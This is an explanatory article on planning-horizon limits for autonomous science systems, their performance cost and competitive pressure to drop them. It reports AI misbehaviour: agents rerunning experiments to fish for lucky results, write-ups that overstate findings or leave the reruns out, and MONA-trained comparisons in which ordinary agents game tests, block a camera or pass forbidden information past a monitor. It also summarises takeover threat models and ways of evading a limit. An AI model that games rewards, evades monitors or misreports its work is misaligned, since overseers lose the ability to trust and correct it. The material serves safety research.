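# Competitive incentives to lift planning-horizon limits on autonomous science systems

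## What a planning-horizon limit is and why it has a price

An autonomous science system is an AI system that chooses experiments, has robots, software or people carry them out, and learns from the results. A familiar example is the self-driving laboratory, in which an algorithm directs automated equipment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle: represent what is known, select the next experiment, translate it into machine instructions, and execute them. The measurements then inform the next selection. Researchers use these laboratories to look for catalysts, materials, formulations and proteins.

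The planning horizon of an autonomous science system is the number of future steps, or the amount of future time, that it takes into account when it chooses its next action. A horizon limit is a cap set on it deliberately for safety. The idea comes from researchers who worry about AI systems in general and think that a system without long plans is easier to control. But long plans are useful in science. A chemist will spend a week making a compound of no interest in itself because next month's experiment needs it, and a system that never looks past the next test would have no reason to do so. The discoveries, time or money that a laboratory loses because of the limit are the horizon cost. This is one case of what safety researchers call an alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system compared with the best less safe one. Laboratories, companies and funders compete,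 so those that accept the limit may lose a discovery to a rival that doesn't. No known law or company policy caps the planning horizon of science systems, so nobody has yet seen how a cap holds up under competition.

### A robot that mixes dyes

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple example. A robot arm pipettes red, yellow and blue food colouring and water into a small well, always 250 microlitres in total, and an instrument measures how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. The task is to find a mixture whose readings match a target. Each round takes about four and a half minutes, and a run lasts 48 rounds, or roughly four hours, without human intervention.

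In three of the six runs a method called Bayesian optimisation chose the mixtures. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, describe it as the most widely used way to find the most informative next experiment. The first 12 mixtures were random. From their readings the software fitted a statistical model that gives, for every untried mixture, a prediction and a margin of uncertainty. It then scored candidates by their expected improvement (strictly, by its logarithm, which leaves the ranking the same):

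$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; b - L(x))\right]$$

Here $b$ is the smallest error so far, and $L(x)$ is the error mixture $x$ would have if the robot made it, which the model can predict only as a range of possible values. The robot makes the highest-scoring mixture, the system adds the new reading to the model, and the scoring repeats. This is greedy selection, which has a planning horizon of one step. The formula has no term for what testing $x$ would reveal about later mixtures.

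Lookahead supplies that term. With two tests left, the value of $x$ becomes

$$V_2(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x) + \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_{x'} \mathrm{EI}(x' \mid x, y)\right]$$

or the gain from $x$ itself plus the gain from the best follow-up $x'$, averaged over the results $y$ that $x$ might produce. *GLASSES* (2015), a paper on lookahead in Bayesian optimisation, has a small example. Suppose the best point lies somewhere on a line from 0 to 1 and the budget allows two tests. A greedy rule will probably try the middle, 1/2, and then has one test left for either 1/4 or 3/4. A two-step rule spreads the pair more evenly. With tests at 1/4 and 3/4, for instance, no point on the line is more than 1/4 away from a test, whereas the greedy pair leaves one end 1/2 away.

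Each extra step of lookahead nests another average and another search inside the previous one, and Jiang, Karrer and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees*, call the full calculation highly intractable. Greedy rules are common at least partly for that reason, not because anyone chose them for safety. A laboratory that already uses a greedy rule would give up very little today by promising to keep it. The promise becomes a disadvantage once good lookahead is practical, which is what Jiang and colleagues set out to achieve.

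In the other three runs, Anthropic's large language model Claude Opus 5 replaced the optimiser. It too could propose only one mixture per round, but it always started with the same five wells: equal parts of everything, then each of the four liquids alone. A well of pure blue dye is unlikely to match a mixed colour, and is useful mainly for learning how blue behaves. In some later rounds the model followed a plan it had made earlier, and in one run it wrote its plan to a text file. It matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 rounds, while the Bayesian optimiser needed 21 and 34 and never matched the third. Planning may have helped, but this comparison can't establish that, because the language model also chose its own curves to fit to the data, the optimiser spent its first 12 rounds on random mixtures, and each method had only one run per target.

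### Three things a limit could cap

*Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines the planning horizon as how far ahead an agent looks when deciding what to do. For example, a doctor who has time for one test and then a treatment plans over two stages. The textbook adds that parts of a system can have different horizons. In a science system, a limit could apply to at least three quantities.

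Greedy selection and lookahead differ in how many experiments ahead they consider. In a Bayesian optimiser, this number is set in the code, so anyone with access to the code can check it.

The outcome span is how far into the future a system's training rewards results. A developer might reward a model only for the quality of its next proposal, or for the discovery at the end of a month-long project. The longer span teaches the model to accept worse results one week to get better results the next. At least one existing training method rewards single steps and leaves humans to judge later consequences through their approval. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, describes the short extreme, an agent that gives no weight to any later time. If its job is to imitate a person, it will never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later.

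The review interval is how long a system runs, or how many actions it takes, before a person must approve what it does next. A cap on this interval constrains the working day of the people around the system as much as it constrains the system.

The dye laboratory shows that these quantities can vary separately. The Bayesian optimiser looked only one experiment ahead, the shortest horizon a planning system can have, and no reward for distant outcomes had shaped it, but its review interval was the entire run of 48 experiments. The language model had the same review interval and the same one-at-a-time interface, yet it planned across several wells. Anthropic's training had set the model's outcome span before the laboratory began to use it, so the laboratory could not have capped that span.

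Review intervals can be much longer than four hours. *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020) describes a free-roaming robot that performed 688 experiments over eight days on catalysts for producing hydrogen from water. Approving every experiment would have required a decision about every 17 minutes, day and night. If the robot had worked only when a person was present, say eight hours a day at the same average pace, the search would have taken 24 days. A horizon limit can cause this kind of delay even if the algorithm makes exactly the same choices.

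### Why a short horizon might be safer

Horizon limits are meant to reduce the risk of losing control over AI agents, systems that act in the world to achieve goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay switched on and to gain resources and influence, since these help with whatever it does later. In their sketch of a hostile takeover, the agent first acquires skills and resources, then wins influence over people, and only then disempowers them. The early steps bring little by themselves, so a system has reason to take them only if distant outcomes count in its choices. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect any such plan to involve a long time horizon, and they name a short one as a way to reduce an AI's ability to make "complex and dangerous plans".

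Bengio and colleagues give horizon limits one sentence, in a list with narrow knowledge, a small range of possible actions and a second AI that blocks harmful actions. They support the measure with reasoning but no experiment. Their argument barely applies to a robot that can only mix food colouring. They think that narrow agents that can act only through something like a drug-discovery robot might be safe enough to operate, although they warn that several narrow systems could collude. The argument is stronger for general-purpose models, which have broad knowledge. A horizon limit also doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that one incorrect command can damage equipment or create a safety hazard.

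The dye experiment contains a harmless hint of the problem. Once the language model had concluded that only measurement noise separated it from the target, it began repeating near-identical mixtures to get a lucky reading, and in one run it simulated how best to get one. This could improve its score without teaching it anything more about the mixtures. Anyone who reads the log can see this behavior, but it could be harder to spot in a plan that lasts weeks, because each step might look normal on its own.

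### The Scientist AI and its experiments

Bengio and colleagues' main proposal is more radical than a cap on horizons. Their "Scientist AI" would be non-agentic, meaning that it would have no goals in the world to plan for. One part of it, the world model, generates theories that explain the data. The other, the inference machine, answers questions with probabilities based on those theories. Research would then run in a cycle:

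1. From the data so far, the system generates competing theories. A theory's weight rises with its fit to the data and falls with its length: each extra bit needed to write it down halves its prior weight.
2. The system proposes experiments, favouring those with a high expected information gain, that is, those likely to leave less uncertainty about which theory is right.
3. The system, in a second role as guardrail, screens out dangerous or unethical experiments.
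4. People perform the chosen experiments, or simulate them.
5. The results join the data, the weights of the theories shift, and the cycle begins again.

The information gain of an experiment $e$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = H(T) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[H(T \mid y, e)\right]$$

where $H(T)$ measures the uncertainty over the theories before the experiment, and the other term is the average uncertainty that remains after a result $y$. Take two equally plausible theories about a dye: either absorbance rises in proportion to concentration, or it levels off when the dye gets dense. A pale mixture gives nearly the same reading under both, so its gain is close to zero. A well of pure dye could tell them apart, and if it does so without fail the gain is one bit.

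Nobody can score every conceivable experiment this way, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network on synthetic examples to estimate the gain. For each example, they would draw an experiment, then a theory, then a result that the theory predicts, and compare the probability of that result under the theory with its probability across all theories. A second network would learn from these estimates to propose informative experiments more often than uninformative ones.

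Bengio and colleagues do not call this a horizon limit, but the score as they describe it counts only what an experiment itself reveals, so the selection is greedy. Selecting greedily for information seems less limiting than selecting greedily for results, since it can favour a well of pure dye that expected improvement would pass over. It would still undervalue work that reveals nothing on its own, such as the chemist's week of preparation.

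A later account gives experiments a smaller role. In *The Scientist AI*, written for LawZero, which is building the system, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write that it neither performs experiments nor desires understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit equally well, the system averages across them and leaves people to decide whether to investigate further. This removes one motive for the system to interfere with the world, but it probably makes research slower than in a laboratory that runs through the night.

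### Whether a short-horizon system can still plan

The main objection to all this is that a model trained with a short horizon may not learn a short-horizon objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a trained model may itself be an optimiser, even when it should not be, and that its objective may differ from the one used in training. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and more than one internal objective can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards a model only for its next experiment. A model whose objective covers only that experiment would do well, but so would a model with the objective "match the target", which has no time limit and could lead to long plans once the model is able to pursue them. If both score the same throughout training, the score gives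 no reason to prefer the safer one.

The five opening wells in the dye laboratory are a milder case of this. The interface accepted one mixture at a time, but the model still planned several, in a conversation that kept the whole run available to it. It wasn't evading a limit, because nobody there had tried to limit its horizon. But limiting a system to one experiment per submission is clearly not enough to make it greedy.

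Defenders of the Scientist AI reply by trying to change the incentive. Fornasiere and colleagues want to remove every training signal about a prediction's effects, a property they call consequence invariance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) formally defines it. Let $Q$ be a predictor and $\sigma$ a transformation that shuffles downstream consequences, all else being equal. A training objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$ for every such shuffle, so that training never directly rewards the predictor for steering the world one way or another. The paper uses this property to motivate, but not prove, an assumption behind its main safety theorem.

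Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory with a hidden agenda is longer, and that ten extra bits cut its prior weight by a factor of 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions. And the system would start every query afresh, with no memory in which a plan could persist. That rule would have erased the language model's plan between one dye well and the next. They grant that hidden agendas need more research. A horizon limit can therefore weaken the incentive to plan far ahead, but it can't guarantee that the system won't plan. A working laboratory can count the weeks it loses to the limit, but nobody has measured how much safety the limit adds there.

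### Who would have to keep the limit

A party holds if it keeps a limit while rivals could gain by dropping it, and defects if it drops or evades the limit for an advantage. Even the dye experiment involved several of the parties that would face this choice: a university; a US national laboratory spending public money; the robot's maker, Trilobio; and Anthropic, which supplied the language model.

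An academic laboratory keeps to the limit if it leaves its optimiser greedy after a competing group has switched to lookahead and started to publish first. For a company that sells automated laboratories, keeping to the limit might mean selling robots that stop for approval when customers would pay more for robots that run all night without interruption. An AI developer keeps to it by training with a short outcome span, although a longer one would make its models useful for more work. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2025, much research was aimed at longer planning horizons. A laboratory could also defect without openly breaking its promise, by leaving its optimiser at one step and letting a language model keep the real plan in its notes.

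Public and philanthropic funders influence these choices. A funder who rewards whoever finishes first makes a horizon limit harder to keep, while one who writes the limit into a grant's conditions creates a mandate, a limit that the recipient cannot drop at will. Governments can also impose limits by law, or even ban long-term planning agents, as some researchers have proposed, but they compete with one another too. Bengio and colleagues think that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can stop this. They hope that agreement will come more easily if there is a safe way to get many of the same benefits. For horizon limits, that hope depends a good deal on how much the limits slow discovery, because the less they do, the less anyone gains by breaking them.

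## How much a short horizon costs in simulations and training experiments

Nobody has measured how much a working laboratory loses under a horizon limit, so the closest evidence comes from computer experiments. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have for years compared greedy selection with lookahead to improve their algorithms, and their results give a rough estimate of how much is lost by capping the number of experiments a system looks ahead. A training method from Google DeepMind gives some idea of how much is lost with a short outcome span. Evidence on the review interval comes from recent work in which researchers let AI agents work on research problems for long stretches on their own.

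### Two coins and a noisy test

Planning matters most when an experiment is worthless alone and valuable in combination with another. A small example shows how much can be at stake. It scores experiments by expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty by which the Scientist AI would rank its experiments. Asano (2022), in *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning*, writes it in a form equivalent to

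$$U(e) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\left[\log_2 p(y \mid \theta, e) - \log_2 p(y \mid e)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is what the experimenter wants to know, and $y$ is the result of experiment $e$. The formula compares how probable the result is for someone who knows $\theta$ with how probable it is for someone who doesn't, and averages this comparison over all possible values of $\theta$ and $y$. The gain is zero if knowing $\theta$ wouldn't help predict the result, because the result then gives no information about $\theta$.

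Another example has two hidden factors, $a$ and $b$, each set in advance by a fair coin flip. The system has to determine whether they differ, and it can run at most two experiments. Each experiment can reveal $a$, reveal $b$, or test directly whether they differ, but the direct test gives the wrong answer 30% of the time.

Looking at $a$ alone gives 0 bits about the question, because $a$ shows heads half the time whether or not the coins differ. The same goes for $b$. The noisy test does better. For someone who knows the answer, the correct reading has a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, while for everyone else each reading has a probability of 0.5. The gain is therefore

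$$0.7 \log_2 \frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3 \log_2 \frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

Greedy selection runs the noisy test, then runs it again because looking at either coin is still worth nothing. A two-step plan looks at $a$ and then $b$, which answers the question.

| Choice of experiments | Bits after the first | Bits after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: noisy test, noisy test | 0.12 | 0.22 |
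| Planned: look at $a$, look at $b$ | 0 | 1 |

The difference is even larger in practical terms. The system's best guess is right 70% of the time after one noisy test, and no more often after two, because two results that disagree cancel out. It would need roughly 30 noisy tests to be right 99% of the time, and a greedy system would run all 30 without looking at a coin.

How much a short horizon hurts depends heavily on what the score rewards. Suppose the system scored information about both coins, not only about whether they differ. Looking at $a$ would then yield a full bit, compared with 0.12 for the noisy test, and greedy selection would look at $a$ and then $b$ without any planning. A score that rewards a broad enough range of information can therefore substitute for planning. But a real laboratory contains thousands of facts to learn, and a system that collects them for their own sake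 could use its whole budget on facts nobody had asked about.

### When one step at a time is enough

There is a classical guarantee for greedy selection. It requires that no experiment ever makes things worse and that experiments have diminishing returns, so that each one adds no more after other experiments than it would have added before them. If $F$ is the value of a set of $k$ experiments, then

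$$F(\text{greedy}) \ge \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right] F(\text{best possible})$$

Greedy selection achieves at least 75% of the best possible value with two experiments, and at least 63% with any number. At any step, adding all $k$ experiments from the best plan would close the gap between the current value and the best one. Under diminishing returns, at least one of those experiments would close at least $1/k$ of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each greedy step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, which gives both bounds.

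Greedy selection gets 22% of the best value in the coin example, which is possible only because the example violates the condition of diminishing returns. Coin $b$ is worth nothing at first but a full bit once the system has seen $a$. Repeated noisy tests satisfy the condition, since the first brings 0.12 bits and the second 0.10. Information has diminishing returns if the results are independent of each other once the answer is known, as with repeated measurements of one quantity. The coins are not independent in this way, because once someone knows that they differ, seeing $a$ reveals $b$.

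This form of the guarantee applies to a list of experiments drawn up in advance. For it to cover a system that adapts to its results, returns must diminish after every possible set of results, which is a much harder condition to meet. A surprising result can leave a scientist less certain than before, which makes the next test more valuable. Laboratories can therefore expect a short horizon to lose little when they take many similar measurements of one thing, but the theory does not guarantee this for real research.

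### Patients, test functions and tuning problems

A clinical trial comes close to the favourable case. Tackney, Woods and Shpitser (2020), in *Nonmyopic and pseudo-nonmyopic approaches to optimal sequential design*, simulated trials in which 100 patients arrived one at a time and an algorithm assigned each to one of two treatments, aiming to estimate the treatment effect as precisely as possible. Before each assignment, the algorithm saw one yes-or-no characteristic of the patient that also affected the outcome. The greedy version considered only the patients so far. The lookahead versions also considered how the assignment would affect the estimate after the next one, two or three patients.

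Over 20 simulated trials, the median efficiency of the lookahead versions was 0.5% to 1.3% higher than that of the greedy version after all 100 patients. A 1% advantage is equivalent to about one patient in a hundred. With fewer than 30 patients, the greedy version was slightly ahead. Tackney and colleagues concluded that lookahead had no benefit in this setting and required much more computation. They then let the mix of patients change steadily during the trial, which might favour planning, and tried a less computationally demanding method that simulates future patients to the end of the trial. Its median efficiency was 3% below that of the greedy version in one variant and 1.6% above it in another, but results varied far more than this between individual trials.

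The result makes sense because the algorithm's choices have little effect on its later options. The next patient arrives whatever the algorithm does, and no assignment makes a new kind of experiment possible. A horizon limit on a system like this would barely reduce its performance, so nobody would gain much by breaking the limit.

In Bayesian optimisation, the method that mixed the dyes, the system can test anywhere it likes, so a plan can do more. Yue and Al Kontar (2020), in *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?*, studied a form of lookahead called rollout. For each candidate experiment, the computer imagines a result, lets a greedy rule choose the next experiment, imagines that result too, and so on up to the horizon. The candidate then gets credit for everything gained along the way. They tried this on five standard test functions, with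 30 runs on each, and measured how much of the distance between the best starting point and the true optimum the search had closed. A score of 1 means that it found the optimum. Averaged over the five functions, their scores come to:

| Planning horizon | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|
| 1 step (greedy) | 0.81 |
| 2 steps | 0.84 |
| 3 steps | 0.81 |
| 4 steps | 0.70 |
| 5 steps | 0.67 |
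| Chosen anew before each experiment | 0.87 |

A two-step horizon beat greedy selection on four of the five functions, but horizons of four or five steps did worse than greedy selection on all five. Yue and Al Kontar attribute the worse results to errors in the statistical model. The system plans with results that the model predicts, so the model's errors accumulate with each further step. Yue and Al Kontar propose extending the horizon only while the expected gain exceeds a bound on the accumulated error, and using greedy selection if no multi-step horizon meets this condition. This rule usually picked short horizons.

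A laboratory like that would lose hardly anything under a two-step cap and only a modest amount under a one-step cap. This gives it a practical reason to keep horizons short, even if it has no concern about safety. But that reason weakens as the models become more accurate, because longer plans then start to produce better results and the laboratory has more to gain from breaking the limit.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*, found a clearer advantage for lookahead. Their method works out the best batch of, say, six experiments to run all at once, but runs only one of them and uses the result to work out a new batch. The experiments in a good batch don't duplicate one another, so the choice of each one takes the others into account. Planning in batches avoids most of the nested averages that make full lookahead so slow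 to compute. In the paper's tests, the method ran only slightly slower than greedy selection and orders of magnitude faster than earlier lookahead methods.

They compared it with expected improvement on seven practical problems, mostly choosing settings for machine-learning programs, with 50 runs of each. On average, expected improvement closed 0.779 of the distance to the optimum, and planning with batches of six closed 0.831, removing about a quarter of the shortfall that greedy selection had left. The gains varied widely between problems. The score rose from 0.738 to 0.937 in tuning a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, but only from 0.730 to 0.736 in a task with four settings where a robot pushes an object.

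On nine artificial functions the difference was larger still, 0.555 against 0.635 for batches of twelve. But Jiang and colleagues had picked these nine out of 31 because expected improvement did badly on them. On the other 22 it had already closed at least 0.9 of the distance, so planning could add little. The nine functions therefore represent hard problems fairly, but not problems in general.

On the hard functions, the planning system at first trailed the greedy one because it spent its early experiments on exploration. It caught up after about a fifth of the budget and finished well ahead. A laboratory that compared the two methods in a short pilot might therefore conclude that it loses nothing by staying greedy, and would discover the loss only on a long project. In a different task, estimating the average height of an unknown function over a region, batches of two cut the median error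 from 6.8% to 3.7%.

A short horizon could have a larger effect in searches for rare active compounds, because there the score counts every hit, not only the best one. Jiang and colleagues treat such searches as a special case of Bayesian optimisation with a cumulative reward. Suppose a chemist can test ten compounds. Ten unrelated candidates each have a 20% chance of being active. Another ten belong to one chemical family, with a 15% chance that all are active and an 85% chance that none is. Greedy selection always tests the unrelated candidates and finds two active compounds on average. A better plan is to test one member of the family first. If it is active, the chemist tests the other nine and has ten active compounds. If it is inactive, the chemist uses the remaining nine tests on unrelated candidates. This plan finds about three active compounds on average, 50% more than greedy selection,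 and planning two steps ahead is enough to find it.

So a short horizon reduces performance only slightly if experiments are alike and each contributes to the same estimate, if the problem is easy, or if the model is too poor to plan with. The loss is larger if the value of early experiments depends on later ones and the budget allows enough experiments to realize that value. In one respect, the benchmarks probably understate the loss for real laboratories, because every experiment in them is available from the start, takes one step and costs the same. A chemist who must first make an intermediate compound faces the same problem as the system with the two coins, and none of these benchmarks includes such a step.

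### What robotic laboratories use now

Robotic laboratories already seem to be mostly greedy, since Bayesian optimisation, which Torresi and Friederich called the most widely used method, usually looks one step ahead. Until good lookahead is practical, they lose little by promising to stay greedy, but BINOCULARS shows that lookahead now takes little compute.

A limit might miss another route to long horizons. In *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network in advance, on simulated participants, to choose a sequence of experiments that would be informative as a whole. Asano used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) in a similar way and reports that it beat existing methods on three simulated problems, in both information gained and efficiency. One motive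 was that some experiments take more resources than others. For example, someone taking readings on foot to find the source of a sound would like to walk as little as possible, and the distance depends on the order of all the readings.

Once such a network is running, it proposes one experiment at a time without explicit lookahead. The planning happened during training, so an inspector would find no planning loop in the code. A limit that only counts steps in the selection rule would not cover this system. The limit would have to apply to the outcome span.

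### Training an agent on its next step

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method with the shortest possible outcome span. The method is meant to reduce reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In some reward hacks, an early action sets up a flaw in the evaluation and a later one exploits it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such multi-step hacks because it credits the early action with all the reward that follows.

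MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It trains the agent to choose, in each situation $s$, the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the sum of all future rewards instead of approval. With approval, the agent can still learn to take actions that help much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not the rewards of later steps.

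In the code-writing experiment, a small Gemini model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests and later for the share of tests its program passed. It earned no reward for making the tests cover the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. For instance, if the task is to recognise prime numbers, ten tests on ten primes are all correct, and a program that always answers "yes" passes every one.

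The ordinary agent got a higher measured reward than the MONA agent, but it did badly on held-out tests, which the researchers had kept back to check whether the programs worked. The MONA agent did much better on those tests. Both agents had received the same feedback at each step, and both had found the trick by chance during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

The model trained with the short outcome span did better at writing working programs but earned less of the reward that the developer could observe during training. The implications for competition therefore depend on which score people look at, and a developer in a hurry who goes by the reward might well drop the short span. The experiment doesn't show how often the two scores diverge in practice, because the researchers deliberately built the flaw into the reward and prompted the model to program badly at first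 so that training had something to improve.

The second experiment used a small simulated grid. An agent has to push a block into a hole, and a camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. There are two blocks. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 per step, so it earns more reward by pushing one block in front of the camera and then putting both in the hole. This takes a longer plan than the intended solution.

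Farquhar and colleagues varied the outcome span in the grid, from one step up to spans long enough for the whole trick. With accurate approval, an agent trained on a single step did what they wanted, while agents with longer spans learned to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the single-step agent solved the task less reliably. A somewhat longer span made up for the errors, and within a range of spans the agent still did the job without cheating. So a developer doesn't have to choose between one step and no limit, but outside a toy world they would have to find that range without knowing in advance what the cheating looks like.

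In a third experiment, about loan decisions, the ordinary agent learned to pass on forbidden information without a monitor detecting it, while the MONA agent did not. The behavior returned when approval depended on actual outcomes. A laboratory training a science system might naturally check which preparatory experiments had led to discoveries and raise its approval for those. Training would then depend on real outcomes again, which would restore some of the incentives that MONA was supposed to remove.

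### How approval recovers the lost bit

The two-coin example shows what the overseer contributes. Suppose the immediate reward is the information an experiment yields at once, and the approval is the overseer's estimate of the information it makes possible next. Looking at $a$ yields 0 bits immediately, but an overseer who understands the problem knows that looking at $b$ will then settle the question, and so adds 1 bit of approval, for a total of 1. The noisy test yields 0.12 bits immediately and gets 0.10 in approval for a second noisy test, for a total of 0.22. The agent therefore looks at $a$. Looking at $b$ then yields a full bit immediately, so the agent needs no further help.

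The approval can be inaccurate. In this case the overseer could undervalue "measure $a$ first" by more than three quarters of a bit and the agent would still choose it. But if the overseer doesn't realise that $a$ and $b$ belong together, the approval is zero and the agent goes back to the noisy test.

With a short outcome span, a laboratory therefore loses the plans whose point people can't see. It would keep the week that a chemist spends on an intermediate compound, because any chemist would approve of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. They think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. It is hard to guess how much this matters to science. The most valuable systems might be those that design experiments nobody understands at first,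 but overseers are also least able to check such systems.

The researchers who developed the method expect it to collect less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition". They advise against using it on current systems, for which they prefer closer monitoring, except perhaps where a company can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures. Their reason is that current systems can do only limited harm, a judgement about the models of early 2025 that may not last. Since even they don't yet recommend the method for general use, it is hard to expect a company to adopt it alone. An agent trained this way can also still cheat within a single step, for example by copying the expected test answers into its program, or try to mislead the overseer.

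### What long unsupervised runs add

A shorter review interval means giving up the work the system would have done unsupervised. For the robot that searched for catalysts day and night, that loss could be estimated mainly by counting hours. The loss is harder to estimate in open-ended research, because a system that works alone for weeks can also waste that time.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. For comparison, human researchers had recently published such a technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen their paper.

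Neither model came close to matching the human improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method also slowed training down. After adjusting for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and the model seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. The language model in the dye laboratory had done much the same with its mixtures. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

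Frequent review would probably have had little downside here. It might have saved some of the thousands of dollars spent on computing, since anyone who read the logs would have seen the models fishing for favorable results. People had to check everything at the end anyway because the write-ups overstated the findings.

This was only one task, and newer models did better on it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it had very likely seen the human paper in training, and it built its solution on a partial copy of the paper's method. Fable 5.1, which also showed signs of knowing the paper, tried to rebuild the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when given the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks, though they also call recent progress exceptionally fast.

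Long runs do better if the goal is a single number. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to shorten the time it takes to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy. Each had five attempts and up to 100 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per attempt. The starting record was 1.98 seconds, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 couldn't improve on it and had to start from an older 2.59-second solution. Fable 5 achieved the fastest time and also did the most specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while missing its purpose. Agents can also carry out known procedures without much help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI says a researcher gave Sol a rather vague prompt and the model found the settings, chose the processors, started the training and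 checked that it was running.

Many laboratories have problems of this sort, such as raising a yield or lowering an error. With a short review interval they would lose real progress, and they would lose more with every generation of models. But a better model can still speed up research a lot while a person stays in charge, as METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows. METR, which evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 as an assistant and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The study compared models, not review intervals, and it counted only human working time, so the assistants may have done a good deal between human decisions.

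Some human review also seems necessary for quality, apart from safety. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

The stakes are already higher at the leading AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration is probably due to AI that does AI research. The estimate doesn't separate agents' unsupervised work from their supervised work, so it can't show how much of the gain would be lost to a review interval. If even a modest part depends on long unsupervised runs, the company would lose a good deal by accepting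 a limit. Outsiders will find it hard to estimate that loss. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster.

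## Economic models of races and the alignment tax

Even a laboratory that knew exactly how much it lost by limiting its system's planning horizon would have to guess what its rivals would do. Economists and AI safety researchers have modeled similar contests, but most of their models describe companies racing to build very powerful AI, where a disaster would hurt all of them. A race to find a new catalyst differs in ways that change some of the results.

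### From extra time to a tax

The idea of an alignment tax began with Yudkowsky (2017), *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, which argued that a project to align an advanced AI takes longer because it needs extra code and testing and can't always do things the fastest way. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea and described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, he also distinguished between finding ways to pay the tax, for instance by coordinating so that a whole group pays it, and doing research to reduce it.

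An essay called *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* splits the cost into lost performance, added delay and added expense. Its main example is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. A horizon limit can have all three kinds of cost:

| Part of the tax | InstructGPT | A horizon limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lost performance | Lower scores on some benchmarks, mostly repaired later | Worse choices of experiment |
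| Added delay | About 9 months of extra training work for GPT-3, later about 3 | Robots that wait for approval |
| Added expense | Roughly 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop | Reviewers' wages, extra materials |

Developers and laboratories can make up for worse performance with more money or time. If a developer has to run the safer model twice and keep the better answer to match the less safe one, the tax is 100% by the essay's measure. Similarly, a greedy laboratory that needs 130 experiments to find what a planning laboratory finds in 100 pays 30% more for materials. If its robots are already working around the clock, it also finishes later.

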